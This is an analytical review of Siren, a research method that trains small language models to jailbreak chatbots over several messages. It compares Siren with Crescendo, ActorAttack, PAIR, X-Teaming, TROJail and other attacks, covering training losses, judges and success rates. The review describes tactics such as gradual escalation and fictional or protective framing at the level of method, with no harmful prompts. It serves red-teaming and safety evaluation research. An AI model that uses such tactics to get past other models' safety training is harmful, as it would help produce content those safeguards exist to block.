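# Siren: a language model trained to attempt jailbreaks over several messages

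## Jailbreaks over several messages, and the methods before Siren

Siren is a research framework for testing the safety training of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Zhao and Zhang (2025) trained small language models to write short series of messages that lead another model, step by step, to content it would refuse to give if asked directly. They wanted to automate this work, which people do by hand.

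Developers train chatbots to refuse certain requests, such as those for malware or help with violence. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply anyway. Companies and researchers also attack their own systems to find weaknesses before others do. This is called red-teaming. A turn is one message and the model's reply, and a multi-turn jailbreak spreads over several turns of one conversation.

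In an automated test, an attacking model writes the messages, a target model answers them, and a judge (usually another language model, sometimes a simple rule) decides whether a reply counts as a successful attack. *SoK*, a survey of multi-turn jailbreaks by Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), describes the process as a loop. The attacking model chooses each message based on its goal and the conversation so far, and the judge scores the target's reply against that goal. The loop stops when the score reaches a set threshold or the permitted number of turns runs out.

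Researchers usually report the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful goals for which the judge records a success. This rate depends heavily on the set-up. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, does not directly compare published multi-turn rates because the studies differ in their goals, turn limits, target versions, judges and stopping rules.

### Why a conversation is harder to police

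For example, a bookshop might instruct its assistant not to give away the ending of a detective novel. The assistant refuses when a customer asks who the murderer is. Another customer asks which characters are still alive in the last chapter, then which of them the inspector visits there, then how the visit ends. Together, the answers reveal the ending. But any reader might ask one of these questions, so a filter that examines one message at a time is unlikely to block them.

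In an experiment, the experimenter gives the judge the attacker's goal. A working chatbot's safety filter receives only the messages, so what it can detect depends on how many it can examine at once. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues distinguish filters that check a single turn, check a whole conversation, or link several conversations. If an attacker spreads the intent over one conversation, only a check of the whole conversation can reveal it, and even that is not enough if the attacker splits the task between separate conversations.

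The earlier messages also change how the target model behaves. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024), in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, measured this effect on LLaMA-2 70b, a model with public weights, using a three-message conversation with the mild goal of getting a paragraph that contained a swear word. They estimated compliance from the probability of the first word of the reply. The second message had an estimated compliance rate of 36.2% on its own and 99.99% after the first message. The third had a rate of 99.9% after both of the others but only 17.3% without the first. When they reworded the third message to name the swear word openly instead of referring to the model's own earlier text, the rate fell below 1%. The open wording would also be the easiest for a filter to catch. The test covered one model, one conversation and a goal that few people would call dangerous, and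 the first word of a reply is only a rough sign of what follows.

Li, Wulianghai and colleagues varied one factor at a time to test why multi-turn attacks work. They found that success depended more on how deliberately the attacker organised the intent across turns than on equal increases in context length or the number of queries.

### What human testers found

Zhao and Zhang consider *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, August 2024) the closest work to their own. This study, from a group at the data company Scale AI, relied on experienced human red-teamers, most of whom had already tested at least three leading models before release. The testers used an ordinary chat window and worked from 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test collection. They attacked four versions of the model Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each with a different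 defence built in and no separate guard model (a classifier that screens messages or replies).

A tester had at most 30 minutes per request. A second tester started over if the first had only partly succeeded, and a third did so if a reviewer rejected the result. An attempt counted as a success only after a human reviewer and then OpenAI's GPT-4o confirmed it. For comparison, the group used six automated attacks, each limited to a single message.

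| Defence | Human testers (%) | Best single automated attack (%) | At least one automated attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7 | 5.4 | 8.3 |
| LAT | 75.4 | 5.8 | 10.0 |
| DERTA | 87.9 | 35.0 | 68.3 |
| CYGNET | 70.4 | 0.0 (developers' figure) | 0.0 (developers' figure) |

The study became known for reporting that human testers succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences with single-digit rates under automated attack. In the study's own table, this holds for two of the four defences, LAT and CYGNET. The testers succeeded against RR only about half the time, and at least one automated attack had already succeeded against DERTA on most of the requests. CYGNET is proprietary, and its zero rates under automated attack come from its developers' paper, which may have used a different system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the conversation). Li, Han and colleagues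 therefore advise against directly comparing the human and automated results for CYGNET.

Li, Han and colleagues also published 537 of the conversations, containing 2,912 messages, as a dataset called Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks. The dataset includes only successful attempts, and the group removed sensitive and export-controlled material, so it can't be used to calculate how often testers succeed. They also left out the models' replies, and notified the developers of the defences before release.

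Human attackers could use many turns, while the automated attacks had only one message each, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of human attackers from the effect of extra turns. Nearly 92% of the successful human attacks on HarmBench took more than one turn, but nobody ran a control in which the same testers had only one message. Li, Han and colleagues suggest this control for future work and say that their results are not a one-to-one comparison with automated attacks.

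Some later evidence on the effect of the number of turns alone came from automated attacks on a model with circuit breakers, which interrupt the model's internal processing when it heads towards harmful content. RR and CYGNET are defences of this type. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) reports a 54.2% success rate for automated multi-turn attacks, compared with an average of 3.8% for unfamiliar single-turn attacks in earlier tests. The gap appears without any human attacker, though the two figures come from different experiments, and the model that scored the conversations did not always apply the researchers' own definition of success.

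In the human study, testers broke CYGNET more often than RR, even though CYGNET resisted automated attacks better. A low success rate under automated attack is thus a poor guide to what a skilled person can do. But human testing costs orders of magnitude more than automated testing, so it is worth looking for a program that works the way the testers do.

### Who chooses the next message

Automated methods differ in what writes the next message and what information it uses. At one extreme, GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) sends a single message and does not respond to the target's reply. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presented the method, which searches for a string of characters that, when added to a harmful request, makes the target more likely to begin its reply by agreeing. The search requires access to a model's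 internals, so it runs on openly available models, but the resulting strings often work on closed models too.

In *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) introduced PAIR, which uses a second language model to write the jailbreaks. This attacking model receives its last attempt, the target's reply and the judge's verdict, and then writes a new attempt. PAIR often succeeds within twenty queries, while GCG in the same study used about 256,000 per request. The attacking model keeps the full history, but the target receives each attempt as the first message of a new chat, without its earlier replies. PAIR is therefore a single-turn attack, even though it adapts. Chao and colleagues suggested multi-turn conversations and specially trained attackers for later work.

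A human tester chooses each message based on the whole conversation so far and on experience with other models. Workflow methods are meant to reproduce this by prompting an existing model to follow a designed procedure, without training it. Three of these methods are relevant to the comparison with Siren.

- **Crescendo**, from Microsoft, opens with a harmless general question on a related topic and moves towards the goal in small steps. It leans on what the target has already written, so that the user hardly has to mention the goal. Russinovich and colleagues compare it to the "foot in the door" of social psychology, where agreement to a small request makes agreement to a larger one more likely.
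- **ActorAttack**, which its inventors have since renamed ActorBreaker, starts from things connected with the forbidden subject: people, books, media, social movements. Ren, Li and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs know their vulnerabilities*, took the idea from the actor-network theory of the sociologist Bruno Latour. The attacking model picks one such connection and plans a line of questions from there to the goal.
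- **X-Teaming** divides the work between four components, all of them existing models. Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *X-Teaming*, have one component draw up a range of plans, another write the messages, a third score each reply, and a fourth reword messages when the score drops. The planner can extend or change a plan in the middle of a conversation.

Siren is a trained attacker, which means its designers adjust the weights of the attacking model (the numerical parameters that determine its output). The model learns first from example messages and then from pairs of better and worse messages.

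### Were the earlier methods static?

Zhao and Zhang justify Siren by arguing that existing multi-turn methods rely on static patterns or predefined chains of questions, and send their messages in sequence with limited regard for the replies. Their examples are Crescendo, ActorAttack and an earlier method, Speak Out of Turn, which uses manually designed techniques.

Crescendo has an automated form, Crescendomation, that responds to the target at every turn. Zhao and Zhang are therefore wrong on the most important point when they describe Crescendo as using hand-written queries and a fixed schedule modelled on the writing of an article. Russinovich and colleagues do print a pattern of that sort as an illustration, and they ran their first tests by hand. But the same paper introduces Crescendomation, in which GPT-4 writes each message after receiving the target's last reply, along with a record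 of the earlier questions, summaries of the answers and the judge's scores. If the target refuses, the tool withdraws the message and tries another.

ActorAttack fits the description better. In its basic form, the attacking model drafts all the questions beforehand and makes up the replies it expects, on the assumption that models with similar training data will answer alike. The current version of the paper adds a step in which a judge checks the target's real replies, and the attacking model then drops the attempt or rewrites the question. Ren and colleagues call this step optional and report high success without it, so much of ActorAttack's reported strength comes from questions prepared in advance. X-Teaming appeared in April 2025, three months after Siren, so it does not count against the claim as Zhao and Zhang first made it.

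An outside paper, *Knowledge-Driven Multi-Turn Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026), classifies the methods in much the same way. It puts ActorAttack among those that mostly plan ahead, and Crescendo, X-Teaming and trained attackers among those that respond to the target. Li, He and colleagues were promoting their own method, so they had reason to criticize all the others. But their criticism of Crescendo is the opposite of Zhao and Zhang's. They say it follows the immediate exchange so closely that it often drifts from its goal.

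A weaker form of the criticism, that a method can respond to every reply and still use a narrow range of tactics, has more support. Ren and colleagues describe Crescendo as dependent on fixed templates and human-made examples, and Rahman and colleagues call it template-based and short of strategic variety. Training an attacker does not necessarily solve this problem. *SEMA-Auto* (2026), a later paper on trained attackers, points out that an attacker fine-tuned on examples from a fixed list of strategies stays confined to those strategies. Siren's training data grew out of a small set of hand-written demonstrations. Zhao and Zhang partly address this concern by reporting that Siren combined strategies that its training examples had shown only separately.

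What does separate Siren from the workflow methods is visible in the formula that Zhao and Zhang give for its next message:

$$x_i \sim \pi_\theta(\,\cdot \mid g,\ x_1, r_1, \ldots, x_{i-1}, r_{i-1})$$

Here $g$ is the goal, the $x$ are the attacker's messages, the $r$ are the target's replies, and $\pi_\theta$ is the attacking model with weights $\theta$. The model draws message $i$ from a probability distribution that depends on the goal and on everything exchanged so far. Automated Crescendo uses nearly the same information, partly in summarised form. It leaves the weights of an off-the-shelf model unchanged and supplies the tactics as written instructions, whereas Zhao and Zhang change Siren's weights before the attack begins and keep them fixed during the conversation.

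Attacking models have safety training too, and Russinovich and colleagues noted that it can make an off-the-shelf model resist writing the attack. Zhao and Zhang encountered such refusals when they ran PAIR with LLaMA-3 and ActorAttack with GPT-4o, and they expect refusals to become more common as safety training improves. Siren's attackers are also smaller than those in other methods, with about seven or eight billion parameters. Crescendo and ActorAttack used GPT-4 and GPT-4o as attackers, and X-Teaming used GPT-4o for its plans and a model with 32 billion parameters for its messages.

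## How Siren trains its attacking model, and what later methods changed

Zhao and Zhang build Siren in three stages. They collect example conversations, train a small model on them, and then have that model exchange messages with a target.

### Collecting the examples

Zhao and Zhang began with two or three demonstrations written by hand, each of which splits a harmful question into a series of smaller ones. They used two styles. Narrative transformation starts from how people protect themselves against a harm, and story-driven imagination moves the harmful question into fiction. A language model then wrote many more series in these styles, and people helped filter them. The harmful questions came from ForbiddenQuestions, a collection of questions that chatbots are meant to refuse. After Zhao and Zhang removed those that closely resembled their test questions, 255 remained.

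They then sent each series to GPT-4o one message at a time, keeping the earlier exchanges in the conversation. A language model labelled every reply as harmful or harmless. If it labelled a reply harmful, they added the message that produced it to the training set together with all the messages before it, even if the earlier replies were labelled harmless.

In the bookshop example, only the reply to the customer's third question gives away the ending, but under the rule all three questions become separate training examples, each with the goal and the conversation up to that point. If the assistant had refused the third question, none of the three would have been used for training.

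The name "MiniMax" for this way of building the training set is misleading. It only means that Zhao and Zhang keep the examples that succeeded against a strong model, GPT-4o. In game theory, a minimax strategy is the one that does best against an opponent's most damaging response. Zhao and Zhang don't solve such a game, and GPT-4o doesn't change in response to the attacks.

As Zhao and Zhang describe the procedure, the whole series of messages is complete before GPT-4o answers the first one, so the second message in a training example can't be a response to the first reply. This matters for their claim that Siren adapts. Selection may partly make up for it, because a series that fits the replies badly is less likely to succeed. Still, their complaint that ActorAttack prepares its questions in advance also applies to their own training data.

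### Imitation, then preference

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the attacking model to reproduce the collected messages. The model receives an input $x$, which contains the instruction, the goal and the conversation so far. For an example message made of tokens (words or pieces of words) $y_1, \ldots, y_N$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{N} \log P_\theta(y_k \mid y_{<k},\, x)$$

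Each token adds more to the loss the lower the probability the model assigned to it. A token with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69, and one with a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce the sum. SFT only provides messages to copy, so the model never learns what a bad message looks like.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) adds the bad messages. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced it as a simpler way to train chatbots on human preferences, without a separate model to score their answers. For a preferred output $y^+$ and a rejected output $y^-$, the loss is

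$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

averaged over all pairs. Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this step, which in Siren can be the model that SFT produced. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The constant $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from the frozen copy.

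Suppose the bookshop assistant has just listed the surviving characters. The preferred next message asks which of them the inspector visits, and the rejected one demands the murderer's name. Before training, the model and its frozen copy assign the same probabilities, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0) = 0.693$. Some steps later, the logarithm for the preferred message is $+2$, so the model is about 7.4 times as likely to write it as before. The logarithm for the rejected message is $-1$, so the model is a little over a third as likely to write that one. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is $0.1 \times (2-(-1)) = 0.3$, and the loss falls to $-\log\sigma(0.3) = 0.554$.

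The pair has less influence on training as the margin grows. The pair's weight is $\sigma(-\text{margin})$, which is 0.5 at the start, 0.43 at a margin of 0.3 and below 0.01 at a margin of 5.

The DPO loss printed in the Siren paper lacks this feature. For each pair, it reads

$$-\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]$$

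The DPO loss as printed omits the log-sigmoid and applies $\beta$ only to the term for the frozen copy. That term is a constant, so neither it nor $\beta$ would affect training. Every pair would keep the same weight however well the model already ranked it, and the loss could fall without limit. Rafailov and colleagues tried DPO without this weighting and found that it can make a language model degenerate. Zhao and Zhang cite the original method and report that their attackers write fluent messages, so the formula is probably a misprint. In another notation error, their list of training samples has the target's replies where the attacker's messages should be.

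### What the rejected messages can teach

In the usual form of DPO, both outputs in a pair come from the same model and people choose between them. Zhao and Zhang instead took the rejected messages from Baichuan-13B, which they describe as relatively weak. They don't report sending these messages to a target to check that they fail. *DCRM* (2025), a study of preference data, has a separate category for pairs from different sources, where the ranking of the two models can be used instead of judging each output. Siren's pairs are close to this category.

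A result by Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, helps to show what the attacker can learn from such pairs. If the preferred outputs follow a distribution $\pi_w$ and the rejected ones an independent distribution $\pi_l$, the model that minimises the DPO loss is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

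The model therefore learns to produce whatever is more common in the preferred outputs than in the rejected ones. If Baichuan's messages ramble or ignore the instruction, the attacker learns to write clear messages that stick to the task. It learns much less about which of two clear messages would get past a target's safety training, because the pairs rarely contain that contrast. The pairs could still teach some tactics if, for example, Baichuan tends to ask for the goal too bluntly. Zhao and Zhang do not analyse the rejected messages, so this is an inference from how they built the pairs.

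*Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) points out that pairs with a trivially poor rejected output also lose their influence early, because the margin soon becomes large and the weight small. *AIR* (2025) found that the quality of both outputs matters even when the score gap is the same. Pairs scored 9 and 7 trained a model better than pairs scored 3 and 1.

However, the weak messages may not hurt Siren's performance much. When Pan and colleagues held the preferred outputs fixed and varied the quality of the rejected ones, performance hardly changed, whereas better preferred outputs consistently helped. This suggests that the messages that succeeded against GPT-4o matter more than the ones Baichuan wrote. But these studies were about general-purpose assistants, and an attacking model may respond differently.

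### What each training step contributes

Zhao and Zhang ran an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a method to measure their effect. They used Mistral-7B as the attacker and tested it on 50 goals. The table gives the attack success rate in per cent.

| Training examples | Training | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 64 | 24 | 12 | 2 |
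| Narrative transformation | SFT | 60 | 76 | 32 | 2 |
| Narrative transformation | DPO | 76 | 46 | 36 | 4 |
| Narrative transformation | SFT and DPO | 60 | 54 | 38 | 4 |
| Story-driven imagination | SFT | 80 | 72 | 72 | 14 |
| Story-driven imagination | DPO | 50 | 48 | 20 | 10 |
| Story-driven imagination | SFT and DPO | 86 | 76 | 68 | 28 |
| Both styles combined | SFT | 68 | 58 | 68 | 10 |
| Both styles combined | DPO | 52 | 48 | 18 | 12 |
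| Both styles combined | SFT and DPO | 86 | 86 | 70 | 28 |

The combined setting provides the strongest evidence for using both training steps. Against Claude 3.5 Haiku, the untrained attacker succeeded on 1 of 50 goals, SFT alone on 5, DPO alone on 6, and the full method on 14.

Zhao and Zhang conclude that SFT and DPO together give the highest success rate. That is true of all four targets in the combined setting, but not in three of the other eight comparisons. With narrative transformation, SFT alone reached 76% against Qwen2.5-7B, and adding DPO lowered this to 54%. In the same setting, the full method did slightly worse against Mistral-7B than no training at all, and 16 points worse than DPO alone. The third exception, 72% against 68% on GPT-4o with the story style, is a difference of two goals.

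A difference of two goals is too small to mean much. Elsewhere in the paper, apparently the same attackers score 24% instead of 28% against Claude in the combined setting, and 20% instead of 28% with the story style, on what should be the same 50 goals. The gain from 2% to 28% and the loss from 76% to 54% are both much larger than these discrepancies.

DPO also helps more against some targets than others. In the combined setting, adding it to SFT raised success by 28 points against Qwen2.5-7B but by only two against GPT-4o. Clearer messages might explain part of the gain, since an unclear message wastes one of only three or four turns. The ablation can't separate that effect from better tactics. It would be more informative to replace Baichuan's messages with clear ones that had failed against a target.

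### The live conversation and the claim to imitate people

In the third stage, the trained attacker talks to a target, basing each message on the goal and the conversation so far. The conversation runs for three turns, with a fourth if the third reply doesn't meet the goal. Zhao and Zhang note that longer conversations would require new training data and might wander off the subject. They also suggest using records of these conversations for further training.

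Zhao and Zhang say in the paper's full title that Siren simulates "real-world human jailbreak behaviors". They base this claim on the way the attacker adapts its messages to the replies, but their evidence for the resemblance is weak. They wrote the first demonstrations themselves and used a language model to expand them. They did not train on logs of human attacks or compare Siren's conversations with human attackers' conversations, although they cite the Scale AI study, which had already released a dataset of them.

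Successful human attacks in that dataset average about 5.4 messages, while Siren sends at most four, though this is only a rough comparison. A proper test would compare which tactics people and Siren choose, and what each does after a refusal. Siren resembles a human tester in sending several messages and seeing the replies, but so does automated Crescendo. A high success rate wouldn't show that Siren attacks like a human tester either, since a program can succeed by methods that few people would use.

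### Is training turn by turn short-sighted?

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TROJail*, list Siren among methods that train the attacker one turn at a time. They say these methods sample several messages at each turn, rank them by how harmful the immediate reply is, and train the attacker on the highest-ranked. They object that this undervalues harmless opening questions that help a later one succeed. He, Wen and colleagues (2026) make the same objection in *Not All Turns Matter*.

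Xiong and colleagues inserted messages with different levels of harmfulness at the start or in the middle of existing conversations. Moderately harmful messages improved the final result, but the most harmful ones triggered refusals and made it much worse than in the unmodified conversations. They also found that in successful conversations the harmfulness score jumps only at the last turn. A training method that relied on the immediate score would therefore give the opening messages almost no credit.

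But Zhao and Zhang describe Siren differently. They deliberately keep the harmless early turns of successful conversations, and they don't rank sampled messages by the harm of the next reply. In the bookshop example, the question about surviving characters enters the training set because the third question worked. *MJ* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) classifies Siren differently from Xiong and colleagues, as a method that assigns credit by preferences between whole sequences.

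The objection applies more strongly to other parts of the training. The DPO step compares single messages, regardless of how the conversation ends. More importantly, Siren learns from a fixed collection of conversations that another model wrote. Training doesn't score the attacker's own conversations, and the selection rule discards series that produced no harmful reply, so the attacker can't learn from failed attempts.

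### Learning from whole conversations

The later methods use reinforcement learning. For each goal, the attacker has a group of conversations with a target and receives a score for each one. Training then makes the attacker more likely to repeat what it did in the conversations that scored above the group's average.

Xiong and colleagues built TROJail around a score for the final reply. That score gives little information about which of several messages helped, so they added signals for individual turns, based on whether the target refuses and whether its replies stay close to the goal.

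He and colleagues argue that a score for the whole conversation can also mislead, because it rewards every turn of a successful attack equally. They removed one earlier exchange at a time, kept the last message, and had the target answer it again. The attack still succeeded in 52.9% of cases, so they classed those missing turns as redundant, while the other 47.1% appeared necessary. Some of these results will be due to chance, since a target can answer the same message differently each time. Removing one turn at a time can also make two turns look redundant when either alone would have been enough. Their method, TRACE, uses this kind of test to give more credit to the turns that mattered.

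The same criticism applies to Siren's training set, which includes every message up to the harmful reply as an equally good example to copy. Siren avoids the fault that Xiong and colleagues describe, but it may well learn to write unnecessary messages along with those that help lead to the harmful reply.

Park and colleagues address the problem by separating a message's immediate effect from its effects later in the conversation. A message receives no credit for progress made before it. They tried two ways of weighting the immediate and later effects and got almost the same results, which suggests that separating them matters more than the exact weighting.

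In *SEMA*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) also train on complete conversations, but their attacker writes all its messages before the target answers any of them. They chose this design partly because a mild deflection in an early reply may lead the conversation to a harmless subject. The score therefore depends on whether the last reply still serves the original goal. When they rewarded the attacker only for avoiding refusals, it learned to ask innocent questions, which the targets never refused, and its success rate was zero.

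Feng and colleagues also trained attackers with SFT and with DPO, the two methods Siren uses. On the test collection AdvBench, SFT averaged 31.0% across three targets and DPO 23.3%, compared with 80.1% for reinforcement learning. Feng and colleagues describe SFT as consistently stronger than DPO, but on HarmBench DPO averaged higher, at 26.8% to SFT's 24.6%. Neither version reproduces Siren, which applies both methods in sequence and has access to the replies. Still, the large gap with reinforcement learning suggests that an attacker gains a great deal from being scored on its own attempts.

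It is less clear how much an attacker gains from receiving the target's replies. In the comparison by Park and colleagues, SEMA and TROJail have average scores within half a point of each other, although only TROJail's attacker receives the replies during the conversation. The comparison is approximate because Park and colleagues ran SEMA themselves but took TROJail's figures from its own paper. If the result holds, the messages drafted in advance in Siren's training data may be less of a handicap than they appear.

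## How success is measured, and how Siren compares with other methods

Zhao and Zhang tested Siren on AdvBench, a collection of 520 harmful requests that Zou and colleagues published along with GCG. They trained three attacking models, LLaMA-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. The targets were the ordinary versions of these models and three commercial models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

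### What the judges count

The paper uses two judges. The simpler one is a list of nearly forty phrases that often appear in refusals, and an attack counts as a success if the reply contains none of them. This can produce both false successes and false failures. If the bookshop assistant changes the subject to the author's other novels, the attack counts as a success. If the assistant gives away the ending but uses the word "never", which is on the list, the attack counts as a failure.

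The second judge is GPT-4, which decides whether a reply contains anything potentially negative, dangerous, unethical, illegal or harmful. It receives the reply but not the attacker's goal, so an attack would count as a success even if the assistant gave away the ending of a different novel. Zhao and Zhang's definition of a successful attack requires output that matches the goal, but neither judge checks this.

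The two scoring methods can give very different results. When the LLaMA-3-8B attacker used narrative transformation against Claude 3.5 Haiku, its success rate was 84% by the word list but 4% by GPT-4, probably because Claude answered this style's questions about protection with harmless advice. The word list underestimated success against Mistral-7B, where Siren's Mistral attacker, trained on both styles, scored 44.8% by the word list and 89.8% by GPT-4.

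Zhao and Zhang base their main results on the GPT-4 judge. They report that GPT-4o's verdicts agreed closely with human labels on a sample of replies, but they don't give the sample size or the rate of agreement.

Later studies mostly use the HarmBench judge, a version of Llama-2-13B trained to decide whether a reply fulfils a particular harmful request. Xiong and colleagues compared its verdicts with GPT-4o's on 100 requests from each of three collections. The verdicts matched for 82% of replies on AdvBench and JailbreakBench, and 95% on StrongREJECT. The guard models they tried matched GPT-4o less often.

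The choice of judge can also change which method scores higher. Feng and colleagues attacked gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, with AdvBench requests. When success was judged by a list of refusal words, ActorAttack succeeded 88.3% of the time and their own method, SEMA, 62.7%. With the HarmBench judge, the rates were 19.2% for ActorAttack and 57.7% for SEMA. They attribute ActorAttack's drop to conversations that drift away from the goal. One conversation meant to obtain a guide to identity theft ended with a question about a famous fraudster's influence on modern security.

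### Siren's results in its own paper

Siren's headline success rates are 90% against Gemini 1.5 Pro, with LLaMA-3-8B as the attacker, and 70% against GPT-4o, with Mistral-7B as the attacker. Each is the highest of nine results for that target, which come from pairing three attackers with three sets of training examples. The lowest are 28% for Gemini and 30% for GPT-4o. Claude 3.5 Haiku was the hardest target, with a highest success rate of 32%.

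Zhao and Zhang don't say how many goals they used for the commercial models. It was probably 50, because every rate for these models is a multiple of two per cent and the ablation used the first 50 goals. If so, the headline figures represent 45 and 35 successes, with 95% confidence intervals of about 79–96% and 56–81%. The real uncertainty is larger, because the intervals don't account for errors by the judge or for the selection of the best of nine results, and the first 50 goals in a list aren't a random sample.

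Rates for the open models appear to cover all 520 goals and are more precise. For example, the Mistral attacker trained on both styles scored 29.8% against LLaMA-3-8B, with an interval of about 26–34%.

Siren did much better than the two single-turn methods against commercial models. GCG never succeeded against GPT-4o or Claude and reached at most 6% against Gemini. PAIR reached 26% against both GPT-4o and Gemini, and 6% against Claude. Siren's advantage was less consistent against open models. GCG scored 92.7% against Mistral-7B when it could use that model's internals, slightly above Siren's best result of 89.8%. With narrative transformation, Siren scored 11–13% against LLaMA-3-8B, while PAIR scored about 21%.

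The attacker's size made little difference. Qwen2.5 attackers with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters scored 26.5% and 30.0% against LLaMA-3-8B, a gap that could easily be due to chance. A very small model seems able to learn most of what Siren learns from its training examples.

### The comparison with ActorAttack

ActorAttack is the only other multi-turn method in the Siren paper. It used GPT-4o as its attacker, while Siren used Mistral-7B trained on both styles. Zhao and Zhang compared the two methods using the GPT-4 judge and a score from StrongREJECT, which includes 313 harmful requests and a method for grading replies. The score runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how much a reply would help with the request. They used a version of the grader built on Gemma-2B, a small Google model.

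| Target | ActorAttack, GPT-4 judge (%) | Siren, GPT-4 judge (%) | ActorAttack, StrongREJECT | Siren, StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 52.9 | 29.8 | 0.360 | 0.383 |
| Mistral-7B | 91.0 | 89.8 | 0.473 | 0.501 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.4 | 81.9 | 0.617 | 0.678 |
| GPT-4o | 60 | 70 | 0.509 | 0.485 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 54 | 24 | 0.238 | 0.232 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58 | 88 | 0.506 | 0.519 |

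Siren and ActorAttack each do better on three of the six targets according to the GPT-4 judge, and several of the gaps are large. The gaps nearly disappear on the StrongREJECT score. ActorAttack's 30-point lead on Claude shrinks to 0.006, and Siren's 30-point lead on Gemini shrinks to 0.013. Zhao and Zhang emphasise that Siren has the higher StrongREJECT score on four of the six targets, but they report no uncertainty for these small differences.

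It is unclear from the paper whether both measures cover the same conversations. If they do, many of the extra successes that GPT-4 counted were of little use for the goal. ActorAttack had more than twice as many successes as Siren against Claude, and Siren had about one and a half times as many as ActorAttack against Gemini, but the method with more successes did not have a noticeably higher average score in either case. The two methods seem to have performed about equally well, although Siren used a much smaller attacker and three or four turns instead of about five.

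Zhao and Zhang also see it as an advantage that Siren's messages are closer in meaning to the goal, with an average similarity of 0.589, compared with 0.208 to 0.365 for ActorAttack. This advantage is doubtful, because He and colleagues found that successful attacks don't need messages very similar to the goal, and a message that resembles the goal is presumably easier for a filter to catch.

Zhao and Zhang did not compare Siren with Crescendo or Speak Out of Turn, saying that these methods involve manual steps or lack public code. The objection about manual steps doesn't apply to the automated version of Crescendo, which other groups have since included in their comparisons.

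### Two later tests that disagree

Two groups have rerun Siren to compare it with their own trained attackers. Xiong and colleagues, who developed TROJail, allowed three attempts per goal, while He and colleagues, who developed TRACE, allowed one. Both groups used the HarmBench judge and a limit of five turns. The table gives average success rates over all their targets and collections of goals.

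| Method | Three attempts, TROJail study (%) | One attempt, TRACE study (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Siren | 47.1 | 64.8 |
| ActorAttack | 65.8 | 36.6 |
| Crescendo | not tested | 28.7 |
| X-Teaming | 73.1 | 38.4 |
| TROJail | 86.2 | 70.0 |
| TRACE | not tested | 87.1 |

Siren trails ActorAttack by 19 points in one study and leads it by 28 in the other, partly because the averages cover different targets and goals. Xiong and colleagues attacked four open models with requests from HarmBench, StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench. He and colleagues attacked three open models and used WildJailbreak in place of StrongREJECT. They also gave ActorAttack only one starting connection per goal and X-Teaming only one plan, which puts methods designed to try several at a disadvantage.

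A narrower comparison removes some of these differences. Both groups attacked Qwen2.5-7B with HarmBench requests, though one used 200 of them and the other 159. If every attempt succeeded independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts would be

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

The next table applies this formula to the one-attempt rates and compares the result with the rates that Xiong and colleagues measured.

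| Method | One attempt, measured (%) | Three attempts, predicted (%) | Three attempts, measured (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActorAttack | 34.6 | 72.0 | 72.5 |
| X-Teaming | 46.5 | 84.7 | 85.0 |
| TROJail | 77.4 | 98.8 | 92.0 |
| Siren | 74.6 | 98.4 | 46.2 |

The formula tends to overestimate, because some goals fail on every attempt. Even so, it shows that the number of attempts could account for most of the change in ActorAttack's and X-Teaming's scores. The number of attempts can't account for the change in Siren's score, which was 28 points lower with three attempts than with one, because extra attempts can only help an attacker.

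A difference in judging is also unlikely to explain why the two groups got very different results for Siren, because their results for TROJail were nearly the same. When He and colleagues gave TROJail three attempts, it scored 91.8% against Qwen2.5-7B and 83.7% against Llama-3.1-8B. Xiong and colleagues reported 92.0% and 84.5%. The most likely explanation for the difference is that the groups ran different versions of Siren or gave it different instructions. He and colleagues used the released model based on Qwen2.5-7B, while Xiong and colleagues don't say which one they used.

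Both groups had an interest in showing that their own method was better. They also trained their attackers on scores from the HarmBench judge, which gives TROJail and TRACE an advantage when the same judge marks the test. For this reason, He and colleagues repeated the marking with GPT-4o. A reply counted only if it received the highest harmfulness score and directly answered the original request. Siren then averaged 67.4% and TROJail 62.4%, while two versions of TRACE scored 77.7% and 80.7%. This is better evidence for Siren than its own paper provides, because it comes from a competing group and the judge takes the original request into account.

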